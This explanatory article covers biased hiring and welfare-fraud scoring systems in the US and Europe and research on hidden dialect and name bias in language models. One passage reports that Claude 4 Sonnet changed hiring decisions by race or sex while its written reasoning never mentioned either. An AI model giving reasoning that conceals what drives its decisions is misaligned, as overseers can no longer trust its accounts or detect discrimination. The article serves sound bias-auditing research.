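Two job seekers suing Eightfold AI, another supplier of hiring software, do not have to prove discrimination. In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in California in January 2026, they allege that the company gathered information about applicants from unverified outside sources and ranked them by their "likelihood of success" without their knowledge or consent. They argue that these rankings are consumer reports, like the background checks that employers buy. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law from 1970, gives people the right to know about such reports, see them and dispute mistakes.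 Eightfold denies the allegations and says it uses only data that candidates or its customers provide. If the plaintiffs win, applicants could learn that software had scored them and see what it had recorded, but they would still need other people's results to show that it treated their group worse.

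## Welfare fraud scoring in the Netherlands and elsewhere in Europe

Welfare agencies use software similar to that used by employers to choose which claimants to investigate for fraud. An agency finds out whether someone broke the rules only by investigating them, so the software learns mostly from records of people whom staff already suspected. The best-documented cases come from the Netherlands, where a scandal over childcare benefits led the government to resign in January 2021. Amsterdam made an unusual effort to build a fair system but abandoned the project in 2023.

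### The childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents who work or study can claim back part of the cost of registered childcare, up to 96% for families on low incomes. The tax authority pays in advance and reclaims any excess later. From 2013 it used a "risk classification model" to choose which applications its staff would check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which draws heavily on an investigation by the Dutch Data Protection Authority, explains how the model worked. Its developers compared past applications that had proved correct with ones that had not, and used several dozen risk factors. Each factor that applied to a new application added points to its risk score. The tax authority automatically approved applications with low scores and sent those with the highest scores to an official.

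One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. This is a weak defence, because a model that adds points for not being Dutch scores people by nationality, even if it treats all foreigners alike. In July 2020, the Data Protection Authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and it later imposed a fine of €2.75 million.

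When the model selected an application, the tax authority immediately suspended the family's payments. Most of the remaining harm came from officials and harsh rules. The official who reviewed an application could not see why it had scored highly, but could label the parent a fraudster for any error, however small. The authority could reclaim everything it had paid if a signature was missing or the parent was late in contributing to the childcare bill. If a parent labelled as a fraudster owed more than €3,000, the authority assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and refused to let the parent repay in instalments. Poorer families often owed the most because they had received the most. The authority also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to continue. It consistently refused to tell parents what they had done wrong.

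Officials also discriminated without using the model. After an alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. Some officials called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest".

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Families lost their homes, jobs and marriages. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims, and 19,000 had received at least €30,000 each in compensation.

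Nobody has established how many of these families the model selected. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes the extent of its role as unclear. If the tax authority had selected applications at random, the same rules would still have ruined families over missing signatures, although foreigners would probably have made up a smaller share of those families. An interview in the University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026) attributes the strict controls to a political climate hardened by incidents such as the "Bulgarian fraud" affair of 2013.

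### The judgment against SyRI

Another Dutch system, SyRI (System Risk Indication), combined records from different public bodies on work, tax, property, housing, benefits and many other matters, and produced "risk reports" naming people who might be worth investigating for fraud. In March 2018 a coalition sued the state to stop it. The claimants were the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, the privacy groups Platform Bescherming Burgerrechten and Privacy First, an association of psychotherapy practices, a national council of benefit recipients and two writers. The country's largest trade union federation, FNV, joined them, and the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty supported their case.

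The legal challenge to SyRI, the Dutch government's system for detecting welfare fraud, succeeded in February 2020. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court accepted that welfare fraud was costly enough to justify a system for detecting it. But it held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked. The state said SyRI awarded points for certain indicators and reported people who scored above a cut-off, but it did not disclose the indicators or how it had tested them. The court could not see how people could defend themselves against such a report, especially as the state did not tell them it existed.

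The court did not find that SyRI discriminated. The state had used it only in so-called problem districts. The claimants argued that looking for fraud mainly in poor areas would turn up more fraud there and confirm the areas' reputation, much like the feedback loop in predictive policing. The judges agreed that SyRI might make biased links to poverty or an immigration background, and said they could not assess whether the safeguards prevented this.

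The claimants in the SyRI case won without any audit. A state that interferes with private life has to justify doing so, so secrecy counted against the government. The government did not appeal, as Privacy First notes, so the ruling is final. In the Workday case, secrecy has made it harder for the plaintiffs, who have to show that the software caused a disparity.

### Rotterdam and selection bias

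Rotterdam used a machine learning model from 2017 to 2021 to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. Each year, the city investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. Some only had to produce documents, while others received home visits in which inspectors reportedly searched laundry and counted toothbrushes.

The city built the model with the consulting firm Accenture and trained it on data about people it had already investigated, each labelled "fraud" or "no fraud". The city had chosen some of them at random and others through anonymous tips, its own earlier risk scores or "theme" investigations of particular groups, such as all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. Such data can have selection bias, meaning that a pattern in it reflects how people were chosen and does not hold for the wider population.

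Suppose 20% of men and 20% of women on welfare have broken a rule. The city investigates 200 women after tips, which are right half the time, and 200 men by checking every man on welfare in one district. It finds 100 offenders among the women and 40 among the men. Although every label is correct, a model trained on these records will estimate a risk of 50% for women and 20% for men.

Rotterdam's training data showed clear signs of being unrepresentative. About half the people in it had broken a rule, compared with about 21% of those the city investigated at random. Only 52 people in the data were under 27, while a representative sample would have included about 880. Age was nevertheless by far the model's most important input, and younger people received higher scores.

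Braun and colleagues, who investigated the model for the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED, obtained it after nearly two years of requests and negotiations. The city refused to release the training data but accidentally left it in the code of a web page that displayed charts. With the model and the data, the journalists ran a version of the matched-pair test in which they copied the data, changed one trait for everyone, and compared the scores.

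The model's 315 inputs included about 20 on language, as well as caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. When the journalists recorded everyone as having poor Dutch, 2.2 times as many people crossed the high-risk threshold as when they recorded everyone as having good Dutch. Recording everyone as a woman instead of a man raised the number by a quarter. Parents were heavily over-represented among the high scores, but recording everyone as having one child had only a small effect, so most of that difference came from other traits that parents tend to share. People in financial difficulty were more than twice as likely as others to get a high score. Because the effects added up, a profile of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to cross the threshold as one of a single Dutch man.

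These comparisons show what the model responded to, but not how often it was wrong about each group, because the city withheld the fraud labels. Some groups might have broken the rules more often than others. Rotterdam could have tested this on the people it had investigated at random, since it hadn't chosen them out of suspicion. The model was also not very accurate. The city's own evaluation found it only 50% better than random selection, and the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell called its results "essentially random guessing".

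Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021. According to the Pulitzer Center, government-backed auditors had warned that some of the model's data could produce biased results and that residents could not find out whether it had flagged them. The code included a test for bias against certain groups, but the city confirmed that it had not used the test. After the journalists' investigation, the city accepted their overall findings and agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background.

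### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to screen new welfare applications. Caseworkers sent suspicious applications to investigators, who found nothing wrong in more than half of them. The city wanted software that would send fewer people to investigators and wrongly flag a smaller share of them.

Its designers took many of the precautions that critics of earlier systems had asked for. They limited the model to 15 inputs, such as a person's assets and previous benefits, and left out sex, age, nationality and postcode. They chose a type of model that lets staff see how each input affects a score. An official would check every flag, and other officials would investigate and make the final decision. The city assessed the effects on human rights, consulted outside experts and gave journalists several versions of the model.

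The strongest opposition came from the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates that advises the city. The designers removed age and several other inputs in response to its criticism, but the council still rejected the project. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was "disproportionate", since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

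The first full test, in May 2022, used recent applications and had no consequences for the applicants. Investigators reviewed the applications that the model had flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the original model's results by nationality:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
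| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against foreigners, while the last suggests bias against Dutch people. The same conflict arose in the COMPAS dispute. Amsterdam chose to equalise the second measure, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. Meeting that standard would not have equalised the false positive rates. The table implies that about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of the others were not worth investigating. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of each group, the false positive rates would still have been about 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for the others.

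The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as people with Western ones, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged more women and Dutch nationals. The city had trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, and selection bias in those cases could explain the reversal. If caseworkers had sent women and Dutch people to investigators on weaker grounds, investigators would have cleared more of them, and the model would have learned to rate men and foreigners as riskier. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation.

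The designers then reweighted the training data, making some examples count more than others. Suppose the data contains 100 people from each of two groups, and investigators found problems with 60 people in the first group and 40 in the second. Weighting the first group's 60 problem cases by 0.83 and its other 40 cases by 1.25 gives each set a total weight of about 50. Swapping these weights for the second group gives both groups the same apparent risk, so inputs that act as proxies for group membership become less useful to the model. Amsterdam applied this method to Western and non-Western nationalities.

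On the stored data, reweighting made Western and non-Western applicants almost equally likely to be wrongly flagged, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the national Algorithm Register, the city wrote that the model treated groups more equally than its existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. But Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting had increased the model's existing bias against parents, a bias the city had not checked for. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that fixing the results for migrants as a whole could leave the model unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women.

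In 2023 the city tried Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications over about three months. The model sent more people to investigators than before and was no better than caseworkers at choosing them. Its bias had also changed direction, and it was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than foreigners.

More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The model therefore probably flagged too many people because its cut-off was too low, and the city could have raised it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Assuming the pilot included equal numbers of men and women, chance alone would produce a gap of 22% or more about one time in six if the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, and about one time in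 thirty if it wrongly flagged 20%. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another year of tests, but conceded that the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023. It had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. The safeguards partly worked, because the city measured the bias and stopped before using the model more widely, but they did not produce a model that was fair and useful.

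Stopping also returned the decisions to caseworkers, whose own bias the city had discovered only because it needed a baseline for the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that the city had gone back to a process with its own biases. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, added that nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council replied that her group had always said the old process discriminated. She and other advocates thought the city should instead have dealt with the rising cost of living and its own distrust of claimants. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find eligible people who had not applied for benefits. A study described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* found similar resistance elsewhere. Even a right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust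 in AI decisions.

### Calls for a ban, and disputes in other countries

Some Dutch critics now want the government to stop this kind of profiling altogether. A state commission on discrimination and racism urged it to do so in May 2026 (NL Times, *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt*, 2026) and again in its final report. One of the commission's examples was DUO, the student finance agency, whose checks on grants for students living away from home had disproportionately targeted those with a migration background (Erasmus Magazine, *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*). In June, Amnesty called for a legal ban on risk profiling by public bodies, and for agencies to stop using it in the meantime (van Trigt, *Amnesty International*, 2026). Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that reviews such systems for ministries, would allow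 profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions, including a ban on inputs such as sex.

Fraud records remain a doubtful source of training data. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, October 2026) describes an internal analysis at UWV, the agency that pays unemployment and disability benefits, which found that its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more heavily. UWV's board had had the analysis since December 2025. A model trained on those fines could learn to treat a foreign background as a sign of fraud.

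In France, the family benefits agency CNAF told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, Amnesty's French section and 13 other organisations challenged the system in the country's highest administrative court in October 2024, arguing that it discriminated against people on low incomes and people with disabilities. The dispute is partly about inputs that measure poverty directly. These inputs may accurately predict overpayments, because people with irregular earnings have more changes to report, but they also subject the poorest claimants to the most checks.

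In November 2024, Amnesty said that Denmark's benefits authority, Udbetaling Danmark, and its partner ATP collected so much personal data that they were carrying out mass surveillance. Digital Watch's *Amnesty International raises alarm over AI-driven discrimination in Danish welfare system* lists disabled people, migrants, refugees and people on low incomes among those Amnesty considered at risk. The Danish agencies gave Amnesty some redacted documents but refused full access to their code and data, so Amnesty could criticise the inputs but could not measure error rates as Lighthouse Reports had done in Amsterdam.

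Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported that month that software used by Sweden's Social Insurance Agency disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, low earners and people without degrees. Their evidence included the outcomes of checks on a benefit for parents who stay at home with sick children. The agency replied that its system was lawful and that explaining how it worked would help people avoid detection. Amnesty called for the agency to stop using the system.

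Britain's Department for Work and Pensions tested its software for detecting fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The internal analysis found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality, but did not cover race. The findings became public in December 2024, after the legal charity Public Law Project obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request and the Guardian reported it. The department said it had no immediate concerns about discrimination because a person always made the final decision. Human review can prevent a wrong refusal, but not the investigation or delay that follows a flag.

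### An audit of a public employment agency

Public agencies also use software to help people find work. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, August 2026) is an audit of Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency. The agency's analysts use a commercial platform called TalentClue to search for jobseekers who fit a vacancy, then send the employer a shortlist. The audit covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from September 2017 to September 2022. It followed the process through seven stages, from the employer's job description to the final choice.

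Overall, women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But for full-time jobs, analysts shortlisted 9.0% of women and 11.9% of men, an impact ratio of 0.76. The ratio was 0.79 for mid-salary jobs, and there was no significant gap for the lowest-paid jobs. Women's profiles were matched to vacancies that paid an average of €1,147 a year less than those matched to men's profiles, and the gap remained in 15 of 20 sectors.

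Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit limited to overall hiring rates, the kind New York requires, would have missed all this. The figures support her, but they do not show that equally qualified men and women fared differently, because the data did not include skills or experience. Almost a quarter of the records also lacked the candidate's sex. The agency's data contained nobody aged 55 or over, although this age group makes up 15.6% of Barcelona's workforce. Either the service failed to reach them or someone removed them from the data, and the audit could not determine which.

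The timing of an audit also mattered. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. This may be partly because the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%, which leaves less room for a gap.

The audit could not determine whether biased training data contributed to any of these differences. TalentClue's owner did not disclose how the platform ranks candidates, so outsiders do not know whether it was trained on past hiring data. Analysts could also filter candidates by age and sex, and the agency kept no record of when they did.

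## Dialect, names and hidden bias in language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mostly from text that people wrote for other purposes, not from records of past decisions. Employers can still use them to screen applicants, so associations in that text may affect who gets an interview. Developers train the models to avoid openly prejudiced statements, and recent models usually pass tests for these. But researchers have found prejudice that such tests miss, notably against people who write in African American English. In audits of how models treat names on résumés, some models favoured white and male applicants, while others favoured Black and female ones.

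### From associations in text to a model's answers

Earlier language software relied on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Training gives similar lists to words that appear in similar contexts, so if "nurse" often appears near "she", the numbers will reflect that association. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that arithmetic on embeddings trained on news articles completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

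The next year Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan introduced the Word Embedding Association Test. As *Bias in AI systems* explains, the test uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. To test whether embeddings link men with careers, a researcher subtracts each name's average similarity to family words from its average similarity to career words. If men's names score 0.30 for career and 0.20 for family, and women's names score 0.22 and 0.27, the differences are 0.10 and −0.05, which indicates the stereotype. Caliskan and her co-authors found that names common among white Americans were closer to pleasant words than names common among Black Americans. They also found that an occupation's association with women closely tracked the real share of women in it, so some of these associations reflected historical bias.

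Developers train a modern language model in several stages, each of which can add or remove bias. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web, which developers have filtered to remove material they consider bad. People then rate the model's answers, and developers train it to give answers that raters would prefer.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge and colleagues (2021) linked a language model's bias to its training text. They gave the model 294,000 questions that each described two people of different ethnicities and asked which one had some good or bad quality. The model tended to choose Jewish people for the good qualities and Arab people for the bad ones. In C4, a widely used collection of web text, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7%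 for "Arab". The gap was smaller in C4's New York Times articles and absent in those from Al Jazeera, so the choice of sources could matter. These findings are correlational, and a causal test would require training models on different mixtures of text and comparing their answers.

### How a filter can remove a dialect

To remove offensive material, C4's developers discarded every page that contained any word from a list originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting "bad" words. Only about 31% of the discarded pages belonged to groups of documents that were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, science or law. In a small sample of discarded pages that mentioned "gay", 36% were neither offensive nor sexual.

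Dodge and colleagues checked whose English the filter removed, using software that estimates a text's dialect from patterns in tweets from different neighbourhoods. The filter had discarded 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in English associated with Hispanic Americans, but only 6.2% of those in English associated with white Americans. The filter used a word list, which cannot distinguish between speakers, and some listed words are much less offensive when Black speakers use them among themselves.

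After filtering, African American English made up 0.07% of the documents. The removal rates imply that its share before filtering was only about 0.11%, so the dialect was already scarce and the filter made it scarcer. Some of that scarcity may be measurement error, since software trained on tweets could miss the dialect in longer documents. But the dialect is also scarce outside C4. *Data Caricatures* (2025) searched 12 open collections of training text for it, and *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) gives the range as 0.007% to 0.18% of documents.

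Human ratings can add to the problem. Developers usually train a second system, a reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and use its scores to train the language model. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites research in which reward models were about 4% less accurate on African American English on average and often scored it below standard English. This is a form of label bias, because the language model is trained on quality scores that penalise one group's way of writing.

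### Judging people by their dialect

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested whether models judge people by how they write. They borrowed a method from linguistics in which listeners hear the same message in two dialects and describe each speaker. They mainly used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard English version with the same meaning. In one pair, "I be so happy" became "I am so happy". The prompts did not mention race.

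The researchers put each text into a sentence such as "a person who says [text] tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with adjectives such as "intelligent" or "lazy". They tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives came from a series of studies, beginning in 1933, that asked Americans to describe ethnic groups.

The models linked the dialect most strongly with adjectives that were more negative than any those studies had recorded for African Americans. For three of the five models, the top five included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which had also been among the top five in 1933 and 1951. When the researchers asked the models openly about African Americans, the adjectives were much more positive, and GPT-4 produced only favourable ones, such as "brilliant".

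Hofmann and colleagues next asked the models to match the writers with jobs. The models were less likely to link writers of African American English with any job. The jobs they linked least with these writers included professor, psychologist and economist, while those they linked most included cook, soldier and guard, along with several in music and entertainment. Jobs more strongly linked with the dialect tended to have lower prestige, although the strength of the link accounted for only about 19% of the variation in prestige.

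The researchers also gave the models hypothetical criminal trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. The models convicted in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. No court decides cases this way, so the percentages do not predict real sentences. But the content of the texts, for example a tweet about a bad dream, is irrelevant to guilt in either dialect, so the gap is good evidence of prejudice.

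The researchers tested Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text to see whether the models were reacting to unfamiliar or incorrect-looking English in general. Such a reaction did not fully explain the results. Individual features of African American English, such as "finna" for something about to happen, also triggered the stereotypes. The researchers found broadly the same pattern when they compared unrelated tweets that people had written in each dialect. This comparison avoided the standard versions written by paid workers, which might be less natural than the original tweets.

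### What training on human ratings changed

Larger models were better at processing African American English but showed more hidden prejudice against its speakers. To examine the effect of human ratings, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained without them, with its successor GPT-3.5. They scored the adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive):

| | GPT-3, without human ratings | GPT-3.5, with human ratings |
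|---|---|---|
| Asked openly about African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Judging writers of African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The first row shows a large improvement in open attitudes, while the change in hidden attitudes in the second row is small enough to be chance. The training therefore widened the gap between the two by improving open attitudes, and the experiment does not show that it made hidden prejudice worse. The experiment also compares only two models, which may have differed in ways other than the training.

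Hofmann and colleagues' proposed explanation is that developers know about open racism and work to remove it, but few people recognise prejudice against a dialect. Common collections of human ratings contained no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. If that is the cause, developers could add such examples.

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had models rate pairs of tweets, one in African American English and the other a standard English version, on 12 traits. They then trained a small Llama model to give each tweet in African American English the score it had given the standard version. This reduced the bias on several traits when the model saw one tweet at a time, but the improvement was inconsistent when it saw both together.

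Even before that training, showing the tweets together had generally increased the bias, though not in every version of Llama. Hiring software often ranks applicants against each other, so an audit that scores one text at a time could underestimate the disadvantage.

Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in made the bias even worse. This is compatible with the favourable answers that Hofmann and colleagues got when they asked openly about race, because a question about African Americans closely resembles the open prejudice that developers train against, and a question about a tweet labelled with its dialect does not.

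### Passing the test and keeping the association

Standard tests would not reveal this kind of prejudice. Many questions in BBQ, a widely used set of questions about social bias, lack the information needed to answer them. A model fails these questions if it answers with a stereotype. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" for 98% of them.

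They then adapted the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure how quickly people connect groups with ideas. In their version, a model gets a shuffled list of words and must write one of two names beside each. If the model puts "Julia" beside every word about weddings and "Ben" beside every word about offices, the bias score is 1. A score of 0 means no association, and −1 a complete reversal of the stereotype. In one run about race, GPT-4 wrote "white" beside all eight pleasant words and "black" beside all eight unpleasant ones.

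Bai and colleagues tested eight models and found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) used a similar test on seven models. The models mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender" in both English and Spanish, but they showed no bias when asked directly.

Word lists are an artificial task, and "black" and "white" have good and bad meanings unrelated to race. Bai and colleagues therefore also tested decisions. They had GPT-4 write short profiles of a Black and a white candidate, then asked which should apply to be an executive and which a secretary. It more often recommended the white candidate for the executive job. The models declined to answer about 20% of all decision questions. A model that does answer must assign the two candidates to different jobs, so the test can reveal a slight preference that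 would seldom change the outcome if each candidate were assessed alone.

Newer models can work through a problem in writing before they answer, which developers call reasoning. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test on 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias, and obtained these average scores:

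| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is the most informative because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in a single model, Claude Opus 4.1, whereas for GPT they compared two different models. Reasoning did not weaken associations unrelated to social groups, such as the negative connotation of the word "cause", which suggests that it does not suppress associations in general. The models may instead detect a social stereotype and balance their answers. If so, reasoning would help less where the stereotype is harder to detect.

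### Why résumé audits disagree

Name tests on résumés might seem to offer a simpler answer, but the main audits disagree even about which group benefits:

| Audit | Systems | Task | Groups favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | 3 embedding models | Rank résumés by similarity to a job description | White and male |
| Karvonen and Marks | Chat models | Accept or reject each candidate, given details of the employer | Black and female |
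| Gao and colleagues | 14 chat models | Accept or reject each candidate | White and male in the 2023 model; Black and female, or neither, in later ones |

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested models that turn a document into a list of numbers. Recruiting software can use these lists to find the résumés most similar to a job description. The researchers put 120 different first names on more than 500 résumés in nine occupations and selected the 10% most similar to each job description. White names did significantly better in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names did significantly better in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. When the researchers compared Black men's names with white men's, the white names did better in every test. These percentages show how often a gap was statistically significant,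 not how large it was.

The result depended heavily on how common the names were. In the main experiment, the white names appeared about 5.5 times as often in a large collection of text as the Black men's names, to reflect the relative size of the two populations. When Wilson and Caliskan chose equally common names, Black names did better in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. Much of the original gap therefore seems to come from the rarity of the names, a form of representation bias, rather than from their association with Black people. Black applicants could still lose places because their names are rare, and disparate impact law is concerned with that effect.

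Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave chat models a résumé and asked whether to interview the candidate. When the prompt was simple and included an instruction not to discriminate, the bias almost disappeared. They kept the instruction but added the employer's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. When the prompt included details about Meta, for example, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points.

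Meta's description included language about diversity, which might have caused the preference, but removing it made little difference. Asking the models to reason first eliminated the gap, but it returned when the researchers added the instruction to be selective. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the candidate's race or sex changed. Its written reasoning never mentioned either, so an employer checking it for signs of discrimination would have found none.

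Removing names would not solve the problem, because the models also favoured anonymous candidates who belonged to an alumni group of Howard University or Morehouse College, both historically Black, over those with links to Georgetown or Emory. The plaintiffs suing Workday fear that software will penalise applicants for a Morehouse degree. These models did the opposite, but in both cases the college acts as a proxy for race.

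*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) is the largest of the three audits. It had 14 models each assess 24,024 pairs of profiles for real job postings. The profiles in each pair were identical except for the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. This gap of 2.12 percentage points is slightly more than the 1.6 points economists had measured among human recruiters at large American companies. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. Most of the later models also favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant preference by race or sex.

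Gao and colleagues suggest that later training first pushed models past neutrality and then brought them closer to it. The pattern fits this explanation, but their evidence for the early stage comes from a single model. Training may also explain why the embedding models behaved differently. Their developers took a model that had learned only to predict the next word and trained it to match documents, so the embedding models may have kept associations that training on human ratings would have changed. Nobody has confirmed this by auditing the same model before and after that training.

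Gao and colleagues found the preference for Black and female candidates without telling models not to discriminate, so such instructions cannot be the only reason for it. But the gaps were much larger in Karvonen and Marks's realistic settings, so the details of a prompt clearly matter. The task matters too. GPT-4 favoured white candidates when it had to divide two jobs between two people, while its successor GPT-4o favoured Black candidates when it assessed each person separately. An audit that gave one model both tasks would show how much of that difference comes from the task.

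*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that one Gemini model scored an underqualified candidate lower when the résumé had a name, whether the name suggested a Black, Hispanic or white person. A nameless résumé is therefore not a perfectly neutral baseline, and a comparison between races alone would not have shown this penalty.

The findings on names and dialect are compatible, because a model might favour a Black applicant's name and still mark down the same person's informal writing. Résumés are usually in standard English, but interview transcripts and social media posts may not be. Employers may also use an embedding model to filter résumés before a chat model evaluates them. In that case, a preference for Black candidates in the chat model cannot help anyone the embedding model has already filtered out.

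### Removing race from inside the model

Because instructions did not work reliably, Karvonen and Marks changed the models' internal calculations. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers. They averaged these lists separately for inputs about white people and inputs about Black people, and used the difference between the averages to identify a direction that represents race. They did the same for sex.

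They then set every input's position along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the average is 4 for white candidates and 2 for Black candidates, for example, they set every candidate to 3. In symbols, a list v becomes v − (v·u − b)u, where u is the direction, v·u is the input's position along it, and b is the midpoint. This changes only the position along u.

This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked when a college was the only sign of race, although the researchers had found the direction using other material. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. The method requires access to a model's internal numbers, so an employer that rents a model from OpenAI or Google could not apply it without the company's help. The study covered only Black and white candidates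 and men and women, so it does not show whether the method would work for age or disability.

### Agents that act for people

Companies now sell agents, language models that carry out tasks such as booking travel or buying goods for a user. An agent makes many small choices that no hiring audit would cover. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, November 2026) used an American survey of how people spend their time to search for bias in such choices.

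The researchers had GPT-5.4 write scenarios with two reasonable options, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. The model then played 20 people from each racial, gender or political group and chose an option for each. The researchers measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates of choosing an option. They collected 506 scenarios with a significant gap, covering all 17 areas of daily life in the survey.

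Some patterns recurred in unrelated situations. When the model played very conservative people, only 25% completed the census online, while everyone in the other political groups did. Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose formal channels, such as an app or a form, 39.9% of the time in 20 relevant scenarios, compared with 57.4% for white, Black and Asian characters. An agent that assumed the same of a real user might telephone a clinic or text a plumber, leaving the user with fewer written records for a later complaint. In almost half the scenarios, every member of at least one group made the same choice, despite their different backgrounds and personalities.

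These figures do not show how common such bias is, because the researchers discarded scenarios with small gaps and tried again up to three times. They did not adjust their statistical tests for the extra attempts, so chance probably produced some of the 506 cases. But when they ran 306 of them on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, the groups' choices followed the same order in more than 92% of cases, so most of the patterns are probably real. It is less certain that the results apply to ordinary use, because the researchers told the model which group each character belonged to, whereas a real agent would have to infer it or learn it from the user.

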